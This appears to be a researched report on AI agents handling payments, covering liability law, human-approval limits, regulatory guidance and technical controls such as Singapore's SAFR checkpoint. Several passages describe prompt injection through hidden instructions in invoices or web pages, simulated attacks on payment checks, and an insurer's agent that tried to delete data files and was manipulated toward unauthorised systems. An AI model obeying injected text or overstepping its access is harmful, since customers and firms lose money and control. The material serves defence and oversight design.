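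The protection generally doesn't apply when a customer gives someone her card or login and that person spends more than she allowed, because the law treats the payments as authorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. When Congress passed the Act in 1978, it had people in mind, such as a nephew who borrows a bank card. For an AI agent, a court would have to decide whether the developer counts as the person she gave access to, or whether the agent is just a tool with which she made the payment herself. Either answer could leave her with the loss. Credit-card law raises a similar question, because its cap on her liability doesn't cover spending by someone with "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card.

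The case is different if a thief steals the customer's login from the agent, because she never gave the thief anything. The official commentary on Regulation E counts a transfer as unauthorised if someone got the login from the customer by fraud or robbery. In the hardest case, which falls between these two, a criminal hides an instruction on a web page, and the agent reads it and sends the money using access the customer gave it willingly.

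A customer has more protection if the agent belongs to her bank. If the bank sends $100 to the wrong payee, against her instructions, it has made an incorrect transfer, which Regulation E requires it to investigate and correct. But wires mostly fall under commercial law, which may not require a bank to refund an unauthorised wire if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure.

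The UK and the EU also distinguish authorised from unauthorised payments, but protect customers more in both cases. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer loses at most £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank might argue that giving her password to an unknown agent was grossly negligent. Both systems also license companies to start payments from customers' bank accounts. If such a company is responsible for an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer, then recovers the money from the company. If an agent's developer had this licence, the same rules would apply, so the customer wouldn't have to work out whose software had failed.

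The UK's scheme for scam victims refunds up to £85,000, and banks can deduct an excess of up to £100. Nobody has settled whether tricking a customer's agent counts as tricking the customer. The scheme doesn't cover honest mistakes, so it wouldn't help if the agent paid a real plumber twice for the same job. In the EU, customers still bear most losses from payments they were tricked into authorising, although negotiators agreed in November 2025 to add refunds for people deceived by someone posing as their bank.

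### Banks that make the customer responsible

In November 2026, Citi, PNC and Citizens told customers that they were responsible for what outside agents did in their accounts. JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced similar policies in October. Kelley and Inteligencia's *AI Agent Liability* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, adds that Citi's terms apply even if someone hacks the agent. Citi makes an exception for customers who use its own agents.

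Banks reasonably object to refunding every mistake an agent makes. They didn't choose these agents, can't test them and often can't see what the customer asked for. If banks had to cover every loss, a developer could release carelessly built software and leave the banks to pay for its mistakes. But customers can't test the agents either, and they have less money to absorb the loss.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act also doesn't let a bank remove the Act's protections by contract. Under Regulation E, carelessness doesn't increase a customer's liability, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. So if a transfer counts as unauthorised, a clause making her responsible for it shouldn't raise her liability above the legal limits. The clause matters more if a court decides that by giving an agent access, she authorised whatever it did. Even without such a ruling, many customers will read the terms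 and never make a claim.

By December, California was examining bank terms that make customers bear the losses AI agents cause, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Lawyers expect lawsuits to test how far existing consumer law covers agents' payments (Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*). The payment network Zelle is a discouraging precedent. Its fast, irreversible payments led to years of disputes over who was responsible for scams (Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2026).

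Suing the developer over a few hundred dollars is unlikely to help. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium pointed out that legal fees can exceed the claim, and that most online tools' terms prevent customers from suing as a group. The association suggests private rules that would bind developers, merchants and banks, as card-network rules bind their members today. It represents banks, which would gain from sharing these costs, but card networks adopted more generous protections than the law required to encourage people to use cards.

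### $100 a payment, $500 a month

Suppose a customer lets an agent spend up to $100 at a time and $500 in a calendar month. She can lose more than $500 if she doesn't notice a fault before the limit resets. If a fault starts on June 1 and she first sees it when her statement arrives on July 5, the agent can spend $500 in June and another $500 in the first days of July, for a total loss of $1,000. Each further month that she didn't notice would add $500.

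How much of that she gets back depends on what went wrong and how the agent paid. In the table, US rules apply and "card" means a credit card.

| What happened | Her loss by card | Her loss by instant payment |
|---|---|---|
| A thief stole the agent's payment credential | $0 under network policies, $50 at most by law | Up to $50 if she reports it within two business days of discovering it, up to $500 if she is slower |
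| Fake sellers took the money and sent nothing | $0 if she disputes the payments in time | $1,000 |
| The agent ordered the wrong goods, and honest sellers delivered them | Up to $1,000, less any refunds the sellers give | Up to $1,000, less any refunds the sellers give |

The card helps most against the fake sellers. It helps much less when the agent misunderstands the customer, because a seller who delivered exactly what the agent ordered has done nothing wrong. The customer then depends on the seller's returns policy.

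With the $100 limit on each payment, the agent can still lose $1,000 by making ten payments, so the limit doesn't reduce the worst possible loss. But it does give the customer time to react. If her phone shows each payment and she can stop the agent before the next one, she loses only $100. A total budget of $500 that renews only when she approves it would limit her loss to $500 even if she isn't watching.

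All of this depends on the bank or card network enforcing the limits. If the limits exist only in the agent's own settings and the agent holds the customer's password, a thief who steals the password can ignore them and empty the account.

The firm that offers the agent also needs a daily limit on total spending by all its customers' agents. If 100,000 people use the agent with these individual limits, one fault could cause the agents to misspend $50 million in a month.

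An agent could reasonably pay by card within a small budget that the customer renews, and pay regular bills from companies she has paid before. It could also move money between her own accounts at one bank, because she can move it back. For an instant payment, wire or blockchain transfer to a new payee, she should approve the payee and the amount herself. If the payment is large, someone should also check the payee's details with a source other than the agent, as in the earlier example of phoning the supplier.

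### An agent as a bank's cash manager

Banks face a similar problem with their own money in large-value payment systems such as the US Fedwire, where each payment settles individually and is final at once. A bank needs cash in the system before it can pay. Putting in too much is expensive, but putting in too little delays its payments, which may leave other banks unable to make theirs. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, tested whether OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, could manage this tradeoff. The model was given three short scenarios, each run ten times.

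| Situation | The model's usual choice | Runs with that choice |
|---|---|---|
| $10 available, two $1 payments waiting, and a possible urgent $10 payment next | Delay both small payments | 10 of 10 |
| $10 available, payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next | Send the $1 and hold the $2 | 9 of 10 |
| Choose how much cash to set aside, at a cost of 1.5%, for a $5 payment and then a likely urgent $10 payment, with $5 almost certain to arrive each time | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

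Aldasoro and Desai conclude that the model closely followed prudent practice, but accept that its second choice wasn't fully optimal. Sending the $2 payment instead of the $1 payment would have settled twice as much with the same 5% chance of being unable to make the urgent payment, though in that case the bank would have been $2 short instead of $1.

In the third scenario, the model made a sensible choice, so a cash manager who read only the answer would have had no reason to object, but its stated reasoning was flawed. According to the published summary of that reasoning, the model considered what would happen if both incoming payments failed, and put the chance of having to borrow at 0.045%. But if the urgent payment arrives, one failure is enough to leave the bank short, and the chance of that happening is about 1.8%, roughly 40 times higher.

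The model's consistency is also hard to interpret. In the first scenario, it still delayed both payments in every run when the chance of an urgent payment fell from 50% to 0.5%, and in seven out of ten runs at 0.1%. Aldasoro and Desai read this as a clear precautionary motive, but it might equally show that the model paid little attention to the odds. The prompt didn't give the cost of delaying either kind of payment, so we can't tell at what point caution became excessive.

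In a further test, ChatGPT's agent mode opened an online form and answered multiple-choice questions about similar situations. Some questions described a client who usually sent $1 million to $5 million and now wanted to make several $50 million transfers. The agent tended to ask for a person to step in when it saw signs of fraud or an operational problem. This is encouraging, but the questions listed verifying or flagging the payment among the answers, and no money moved.

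Aldasoro and Desai describe their work as a first step. They tested one agent in simplified situations and left out the rules of any particular payment system. They want people to stay involved in high-stakes decisions. In the working paper, they suggested that routine cash management could be automated, but in the later journal version they wrote more cautiously that such models "may assist" with it. Newer models would probably do better on the arithmetic, but the experiment can't show how they would behave during a crisis.

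A bank could start by letting an agent choose the order of small, non-urgent payments within a day. If the agent holds a payment back by mistake, staff can still send it that afternoon, whereas they can't recall a payment it has sent. But if many banks used similar agents, and each agent cautiously waited for incoming money before paying, none of the banks would receive any and the payment system would stop. The bank would therefore need to set a time each day after which the agent can't hold a payment without a person's agreement.

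## Does a human approver catch the agent's mistakes?

A human approver protects customers only by noticing the agent's mistakes. In experiments, people often miss mistakes that look like ordinary cases, even when they feel sure they have checked. For many decisions, a bank has better ways to find errors than having someone review every case.

### Watching a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A loan officer might see an income of $84,000 in the agent's summary and approve the electrician's loan without opening his tax return, which lists $84,000 as his total sales, not his income. She might also miss a problem because the agent didn't flag it.

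*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes why people struggle to supervise automated industrial plants from a control room. Engineers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch for the machine's failures. That person loses skill through lack of practice and struggles to concentrate on a screen where almost nothing happens. When the machine fails, the situation is often unusual and demands more skill than normal.

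*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises later research that also found that reliable automation encourages people to monitor it less, and that higher levels of automation leave them less able to understand what the system is doing or to step in. Hsu and colleagues cite similar evidence about drivers who have to take over from a self-driving car.

A heavy workload makes mistakes even harder to catch. Someone who approves 600 actions in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, without a break. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, six of the 600 are mistakes. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, the reviewer sees about three mistakes in a five-day week, and could be right 99.9% of the time by approving everything. If a proper check takes five minutes, each person can review only 96 actions a day, so the bank would need six or seven reviewers instead of one.

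Checking an AI's work less closely can be sensible. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they did this when the stakes were low or the AI had done well before. One said that after seeing it do a good job, "then I become mindless". But some realized they had stopped paying attention only when something visibly went wrong, such as the AI citing an article that didn't exist. A bank can't rely on visible errors to remind approvers to check if the first sign of a mistake is a customer's missing money.

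### Experiments with lenders and programmers

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked members of the public, recruited online, to predict whether borrowers would default, with or without an algorithm's help. The algorithm generally made their predictions more accurate. But participants couldn't tell how accurate the algorithm was, and how much they relied on it didn't depend on how well it performed.

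*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a larger experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The participants were 1,411 professionals who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a loan or a job.

The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier taken part in two tasks. In the loan task, each received experimental money worth about €4.30, which was tripled, and then decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model, a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and a "fair" AI that did not. About a third of the professionals worked with each kind, and the rest worked alone. The professionals in banking earned whatever one of their chosen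 borrowers had repaid.

The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, for instance with two minus signs beside "Female". The professionals were still as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one.

This experiment can't provide a catch rate, because a choice between two applicants had no right answer. But the professionals were not filtering out discrimination, or they would have followed the generic AI less often than the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices, but nationality bias remained because they could override its advice to suit their own preferences. Before making any choices, Germans had tended to say they preferred German applicants, and Italians had tended to say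 they preferred Italians.

Automation bias is only part of the explanation. An early summary from the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they followed fair and unfair systems equally. Both can be true if the advice had only a modest influence. Overrides do not prove careful review, because people can also override good advice for bad reasons.

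Both AI groups saw explanations, so Gaudeul and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of explaining a recommendation. The professionals who saw the generic AI may also have had a financial motive to follow it. Its loan model classified 91.7% of applicants correctly, compared with 84.5% for the fair AI's model, though the researchers didn't check either figure on a separate set of applicants. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

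Neither of these experiments involved an agent that carries out a whole task, but a study by Dissanayake and colleagues did. In it, 36 people completed programming tasks using a coding agent. The agent sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes made an error that caused an automatic check to fail, and sometimes made an error that passed every check. Participants readily found the errors that caused a check to fail. They felt highly confident even when they missed the other errors, which they often did because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence of a defect.

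A bank's software can already stop a payment with an invalid account number. The bank needs a human approver to catch a payment with a valid account number and a plausible amount but the wrong recipient. The coding experiment suggests people are weakest at catching this kind of mistake. The experiment was small and didn't involve finance, but silent defects also get through in real software. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a case in which an agent from Lovable, an app-building service, wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked. Nobody noticed, and the fault reached more than 170 apps.

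### Telling real approval from a reflex

At T2 on the autonomy scale, a person approves every material action. Hsu and colleagues verify this from the approval log, not from a software setting. The log should show that reviewers take time, sometimes edit the agent's proposals and sometimes reject them. Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as T3 if the log shows that reviewers approve proposals reflexively. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and a person takes over only when called.

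The new label reflects who makes the decision, since if reviewers approve whatever appears, the agent's choice takes effect just as it would without them. The reclassified agent may be riskier than one designed for T3, because developers who expected a person to check everything may not have built it to ask for help.

Each sign of careful approval can mislead when a bank uses it alone.

| Sign in the log | What suggests real approval | How it can mislead |
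|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Harder cases take longer than easy ones | A reviewer can leave a case open during a phone call |
| Edits | Reviewers correct amounts, names or reasons | Many edits only change the wording |
| Rejections | Reviewers refuse actions for reasons that later prove right | A very good agent gives them little to reject |
| Planted errors caught | Reviewers stop most of the mistakes the bank inserts | Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones |

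Suppose two reviewers each check 12,000 actions a month, of which 1%, or 120, are wrong. One reviewer catches 72 of the mistakes and wrongly rejects 48 correct actions. The other rejects 120 actions at random and catches about one mistake. Both reject 1% of actions, so a manager who looks only at the rejection rate can't tell them apart.

Hsu and colleagues suggest that banks test reviewers by periodically inserting incorrect actions among the real ones and measuring how many the reviewers catch. In the example, the careful reviewer would stop about 60% of them and the random one about 1%. Software has to intercept any planted payment that a reviewer approves, so that no money moves.

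The test needs enough planted errors to estimate the catch rate well. If a reviewer catches 30 out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. Estimating it to within five percentage points either way takes around 370 planted errors, which a bank could reach by combining several reviewers' results. The errors should also resemble the agent's real ones. A bank could reuse past mistakes with the names and amounts changed, but the changes should be realistic, because an obvious error, such as a $9 million payment to a small shop, would test very little.

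Inserting three errors a day among 600 actions may also keep reviewers alert. If the agent makes only three real mistakes a week, most of the errors reviewers see will be planted. A bank that stops planting errors therefore shouldn't assume that its reviewers will keep catching mistakes at the measured rate.

By the earlier formula, human review isn't worth its cost if reviewers catch too small a share of the agent's mistakes, so a bank that never tests its reviewers can't tell whether to keep paying for them.

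A careful reviewer can still score low if the screen shows the agent's summary but hides the original document, or if the bank judges reviewers on how many cases they finish. Hsu and colleagues require the screen at T2 to show exactly what an action will affect, such as which account. They also suggest forcing reviewers to engage when specific dangers arise. For example, a bank could make a reviewer type the last four digits of a new supplier's account number from the original invoice before releasing a payment.

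### What authorities ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also names automation bias as something overseers should stay aware of. Lenders must assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. The Act's high-risk rules generally exclude fraud detection, so these duties would do little to protect someone whose account a fraud agent freezes.

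Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since professionals in the Commission's own experiment knew the AI was biased and followed it anyway. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), oversight under Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy. To check for discrimination, an overseer would have to apply EU law rather than the developer's statistical measure of fairness, and that law depends heavily on context and judges' intuition. Without an agreed right answer, it is hard to prove that automation bias distorted a particular decision.

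The Financial Stability Board's guidance is voluntary but more specific about agents. In its June 2026 draft, the FSB distinguished meaningful oversight from "tick-the-box" compliance. It said that reviewers need "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and that firms should investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them. It also advised firms to assign monitoring to staff who didn't help design the system.

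The draft listed six common forms of oversight. A person can approve every decision, which the FSB thought might suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health insurance claims. AI can alert a person to problems, or a person can step in only when necessary. For highly autonomous agents, people can set the limits and manage the overall effect. The list also included a kill switch and a way for customers to appeal.

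The FSB considered it impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in real time as firms use more agents. In one case study from its final report, agents at a large multinational bank monitor more than 80 million transaction signals a day, according to *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險* (葉, 2026). Reviewing each signal for ten seconds would take about 28,000 people working eight-hour days.

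The final report nevertheless called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). A bank might require approval for a payment above $10,000, a payee the customer has never paid before, or a step outside the agent's original task. Triggers let the bank ask for human judgement in a few cases, since no one can watch all of them.

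The FSB dropped its suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents "do not reason like humans". A manager who can tell when an employee is unsure may find no such signs in an agent. In one case study, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files (DIGIT's *12 steps to safer AI adoption in financial services* (2026)). In its final report, the FSB also warns that staff may lose skills as AI takes over their work, a concern Bainbridge raised in 1983.

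In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that it was more important for firms to retain overall accountability than for a person to approve individual decisions (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). A firm that takes this approach needs other evidence that its agents are working properly.

### Replies from industry

In its reply to the FSB's draft, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large financial firms, opposed any wording that might require human oversight in every case. For lower-risk and internal uses, it preferred automated controls, alerts, independent testing and comparisons with other models. It argued that these could work better than manual steps that add no value, as long as the firm remained clearly accountable.

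GFMA's argument for fewer human reviewers has merit, although its members would save money as a result. A reviewer who clicks through 600 harmless file updates costs a salary and may catch almost nothing. The argument is much weaker for credit refusals or large payments, and GFMA limited it to lower-risk uses. GFMA also wanted firms to be free to choose how they achieve effective oversight, which makes it more important for someone to measure whether that oversight works.

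EthicAI, a British company that assesses how organisations govern AI, told the FSB of a gap between what organisations attest to and what assessors observe (*Response to Consultation*). The company sells independent assessments, so it benefits when regulators worry about that gap. Still, a bank can easily write a policy saying that people approve every payment, and it can only find out whether they check anything by examining its logs and planting errors.

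### Alternatives to approving every case

A bank can find mistakes in at least four other ways. Each suits different decisions.

| Method | Decisions it suits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Check a random sample afterwards | Frequent, reversible actions, such as case notes and card declines | Rare, serious mistakes |
| Send hard cases to a person | Borderline credit refusals, large payments, unusual fraud alerts | Cases the agent gets wrong with confidence |
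| Let customers appeal | Credit refusals, payment holds and account freezes | Secret decisions, and mistakes customers don't notice or challenge |
| Have another model monitor the agent | Fraud screening, draft reports and other high-volume work | Faults that both models share |

Sampling works well when a fault affects many cases. Suppose an agent updates 10,000 customer records a day and normally gets 1% wrong. Staff check 100 of them and investigate if they find four or more errors. If a fault raises the error rate to 5%, they have about a 74% chance of noticing on the first day and a 93% chance within two. When there is no fault, they would still investigate unnecessarily about once every 54 days. But if only one record in the 10,000 has a serious error, the sample has a 1% chance of including it. Sampling also catches a wrong payment only after the agent has sent it, which is too late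 if nobody can recall it.

**Reviewing only the hardest cases** lets a bank spend more time on each one without adding staff hours. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 loan applications and makes 20 mistakes. A reviewer who spends 48 seconds on each application might catch 30% of the mistakes, or six. In the same 800 minutes, the reviewer could spend eight minutes on each of the 100 hardest cases. If those cases contain 12 of the mistakes and the extra time raises the catch rate to 80%, the reviewer would catch nine or ten.

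This works only if the bank can identify the hard cases. In the example, the selected 100 have to contain at least eight of the 20 mistakes, or the reviewer would do better to skim everything. Asking the agent how confident it is won't reveal its confident mistakes, so the bank should also select cases for review based on facts, such as the size of the loan or a large difference between this year's income and last year's.

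A second approver can help with the most serious cases, and the FSB's draft suggested dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value. Two people who each catch 60% of mistakes would together catch 84% if they worked independently. They will catch fewer if the second person sees the first one's approval and assumes somebody has already checked. A bank can hide the first decision until the second reviewer has made their own.

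**Customer appeals** can give the bank information it may not have. The electrician knows his own profit, and a customer with a frozen account knows whether she made the payment. Appeals work best for decisions that customers learn about quickly and the bank can still correct. Customers can't appeal a mistaken suspicious-activity report, because it is kept secret from them, and few will complain that the bank lent them too much. If only 5% of wrongly refused applicants appeal, the bank learns of 50 mistakes out of 1,000, probably from people with more time and confidence than the rest. When an appeal succeeds, the bank should therefore look for similar cases and correct those too.

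The person who handles an appeal also has to look at the evidence afresh. If they see only the agent's reasons for the original decision, the appeal has the same weakness as ordinary approval.

Another AI model can check every action the agent takes, at any hour. The Financial Stability Board expected firms to need more of this monitoring as their use of AI grows. Some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes that it is still difficult to build systems that verify their own work effectively.

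Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes, and a monitoring model catches 90% of the mistakes it is able to recognise. If it can recognise all of them, 100 get through. But if 500 come from a tax form that both models misread, the monitor misses those and 50 of the others, so 550 get through. Using a different company's model as the monitor may help, but giving the monitor different evidence matters more. If both models read the same forged invoice, they may both accept it, whereas a monitor that checks the supplier's account number against the bank's own records might catch the fraud.

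People still have to handle the monitor's alerts. If it wrongly flags 1% of the 99,000 correct actions, it produces 990 false alarms on top of the real ones, and the people reviewing them can fall into the same habit of clicking through. Alerts can also come too late. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* warns that as agents become more autonomous, they may return control to people only after a consequential action has begun or finished. Someone alerted after a wire has gone through can investigate it but can't prevent it.

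Large payments to new recipients are therefore among the few actions for which individual approval is hard to replace. If a bank reserves human review for these payments and uses the other methods elsewhere, each reviewer can have far fewer cases. With 20 such payments a day, one person could spend 15 minutes on each, phone the supplier and still have three hours left in an eight-hour day.

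## How are the limits built into an agent?

A bank can write a limit into an agent's instructions, such as "never pay more than $10,000". The agent will usually follow it, but a language model processes both its instructions and the documents it works on as text, so a sentence hidden in an invoice can lead it to ignore the limit. In a safer design, the model can only propose an action, and separate software with fixed rules permits or blocks it. That software compares the amount with the limit and doesn't need to understand the invoice. It gives the same result for the same input, so the bank can test it thoroughly.

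### One payment under Singapore's framework

On July 3, 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with a group of financial and technology firms. "Runtime" means when the agent is at work rather than being tested. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the framework's main idea as a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution.

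Suppose a furniture company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The company's mandate allows payments of up to $25,000 each and $60,000 a day to suppliers on an approved list. A person must approve the first payment after a supplier changes its bank details. The agent reads an invoice and proposes to pay a timber supplier $18,000.

The agent first produces a structured record of its proposed action, its reasons and its evidence, which in this case is the invoice and a delivery note. Software then checks the agent's identity against a register and stops the process if the agent isn't listed. Next, the software retrieves the applicable rules from a controls repository, which can hold the bank's own policies, legal requirements and the company's mandate. A component called the disposition engine compares the proposal with those rules. It can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it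 automatically, or let it proceed but flag it for monitoring.

The $18,000 is within both limits, but the supplier's account number changed last week, so the engine escalates the payment. The company's treasurer phones the supplier on a number from an old contract, learns that nobody there changed the account, and rejects the payment. A log records the proposal, the rules applied and the outcome. Software can add entries to this log but can't alter earlier ones without leaving a trace.

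Firms can connect an agent to the framework in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. Developers can build the agent to produce the record before each action, or a gateway can intercept the requests that an existing agent sends to other systems. A gateway is easier to add to an agent the bank bought. It controls only the requests that pass through it, so the bank also has to remove any password that would let the agent reach the payment system directly.

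SAFR has no legal force. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is not regulatory guidance, a statement of what supervisors expect, or an indication of future guidance. Firms including Mastercard, Visa, OCBC and Manulife contributed examples of its use, which shows some industry interest but isn't evidence that the checks prevent losses.

MAS is now extending the work to customers' own agents. In November its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced a common "know your agent" protocol that would let a bank see whom an agent represents, what authority it has and how reliable it is (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). MAS also plans trials in which companies set their treasury agents' mandates and banks add their own controls, so an action would have to satisfy both. Hong Kong's banking regulator has started a similar effort, Project SAGE, to explore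 safeguards for autonomous transactions, according to *Know your agent* (Cheng, 2026).

### Permission for exactly one action

A sound check can still fail if the action changes afterwards. Suppose software approves the $18,000 payment to the timber supplier, but a fault or an attacker replaces the account number before the bank sends the money. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) propose a way to guard against this in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*.

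In one design, the agent fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the amount, recipient, payment system, mandate and accountable owner. Independent software checks the form and issues a signed permission containing a hash, a short code calculated from the form's exact contents. If anyone changes the recipient, the code no longer matches. The permission also has an expiry time and a number that works only once. The payment system verifies all of this itself before moving money, so it doesn't rely on the agent's report that a check took place.

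The software gives a reason code for each refusal, such as an expired mandate. The bank also stores the model's explanation, which may help staff investigate a problem. The software doesn't use that explanation to decide whether to grant permission, so an agent can't get past the limit by arguing.

Gong and colleagues tested three designs on 36 simulated attacks and eight legitimate actions, spread over treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. The first design gave the agent direct access to the payment system, and the agent executed all 36 attacks. The second checked the agent's proposals in the software around it. This stopped the 16 attacks that involved excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired mandates or missing approvals, but let through the other 20, which used outdated rules, injected instructions, a switched recipient or payment system, or the same permission twice. The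 third, full design stopped all 36. All three designs allowed the eight legitimate actions.

These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would fail in a bank. The tests used no live language model, and Gong and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the defences. They didn't simulate a stolen signing key or an attack on the checking software.

Where the check runs also matters. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checks an agent's actions against written policies, but it runs inside the same program as the agent. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that any code in that program could in principle bypass the check, and argues for a rival design that keeps the check separate from the agent.

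Even with perfect separation, the bank must still choose good rules. Software can enforce a $25,000 limit, but Gong and colleagues accept that people must judge whether that limit is sensible and correct instructions that were valid but wrong. They also exclude duties that are hard to reduce to a yes-or-no test before the agent acts, such as judging whether an investment suits a customer. Fixed software can confirm that a fund is on the approved list for retirees, but not that a particular retiree should buy it.

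### Layers of containment

No single check catches every failure, so a bank needs several that fail for different reasons. Hsu and colleagues list 55 controls in six layers. The examples below apply these controls to the furniture company's agent.

| Layer | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent's own behaviour | It states its plan first, flags irreversible steps and refuses unrelated work |
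| Tools | What the agent can reach | Its credential expires after an hour and can pay only listed suppliers, up to the caps |
| Harness, the software that runs the agent | When the agent must stop | It waits for approval if bank details have changed |
| Environment | Where the agent runs | It has no access to other company systems or the open internet |
| Between agents | What one agent can pass to another | The agent that reads invoices can't give instructions to release money |
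| Shared platform | Who can change the agents built on it | A new version needs an owner, a test and a way back to the old one |

If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay $40,000 to a criminal's account, the model may detect the fraud and refuse. If it doesn't, the credential still can't pay an account that isn't on the list. The criminal could try to get the account onto the list by impersonating a supplier, but a change of bank details requires approval. If the approver approves it without checking, the $25,000 cap still blocks the payment. A request for $20,000 would then go through, but the daily cap limits how many such payments can be made each day.

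The layers are less independent than the table suggests if they rely on the same data. For example, a false entry in a shared supplier list defeats both the credential check and the permission software. The documents that describe the layers can also be wrong. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a policy that limits an agent to reading data when its credential also lets it write. The bank therefore has to inspect the running system and attempt a few forbidden actions before it relies on any of these controls.

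A mistake does more damage on a shared platform. If thousands of employees build agents from the same template and the template grants too much access, every agent will have too much access. Hsu and colleagues want such a platform to enforce its own limit, in software, on what any agent built on it can do. A single agent that exceeds the limit would disprove the platform's claim to enforce it.

These limits resemble the ones that investors already set for people. Ravi Menon, who used to run MAS, pointed out in November that a family office doesn't approve every trade by an outside portfolio manager, and asked why an AI agent should get "looser boundaries" than an experienced manager (Tan (2026), in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). But a portfolio manager places perhaps dozens of orders a day and usually notices when something is badly wrong. An agent can place thousands, so its mandate also needs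 limits on how fast it can place orders, which mandates for people have not included.

### Limits on totals and chains

Like the shopping agent's $100 limit, a $10,000 approval threshold doesn't cap total spending. An agent can pay a supplier $36,000 in four payments of $9,000 without asking anyone, perhaps only because the supplier sent four invoices. To catch this, the software has to add up payments to the same recipient over, say, a week.

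Limits on totals are harder to enforce when several agents work at once. Suppose the furniture company has spent $50,000 of its $60,000 daily limit, and two agents each propose an $8,000 payment at the same moment. The software checks each payment against the remaining $10,000 and permits both, which brings the total to $66,000. Single-use permissions don't prevent this, because each agent has a valid one. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a gate that updates the shared total in the same step that permits the action. The first payment reduces the remaining limit to $2,000 before the gate checks the second, so the gate refuses the second payment.

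An agent that can create helpers could exceed its spending limit through them. If an agent with a $500 budget starts five helpers and each gets its own $500, the group can spend $3,000. The agent and its helpers should share the original $500.

Limits also have to apply across all the steps of a task. Accountants have long had one person enter a bill and another pay it, so that stealing money takes two people. Hopper, in *Regulators Across the Globe Aligning on AI Policy*, calls this separation the first control to break when one agent covers several steps, and would assign processing, approval and release to different parties. Splitting the work between two agents isn't enough if both use the same credential or rely on the same evidence.

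### Making actions easier to undo

Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on how the bank designs it. A payment may be final once it leaves the bank, for example, but the bank can choose when to send it.

| Technique | Example | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed execution | The bank waits 30 minutes before sending a payment | Nobody checks during the wait, or the payment is urgent |
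| Cancellation window | The customer can cancel an order until 6 p.m. | The customer doesn't see the message in time |
| Provisional status | The bank credits a disputed sum but may take it back | The customer has already spent it |
| Staged release | The agent pays $1,000 first and $49,000 once the supplier confirms | A fraudster will also confirm |
| Compensation | The bank pays the late fee that its mistake caused | Money can't restore a lost home or a missed deadline |

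Delay is most useful against a fault that affects many payments. If an agent approves 200 payments an hour and the bank waits 30 minutes before sending each one, about 100 are always in the queue. Staff who spot a fault within half an hour of its start can cancel every wrong payment. If they take two hours, the bank has already sent 300 of the 400 payments the agent approved in that time. The bank should match the delay to how quickly it usually finds faults, but it can't extend the delay indefinitely, because customers need their payments to arrive and the law may set a deadline.

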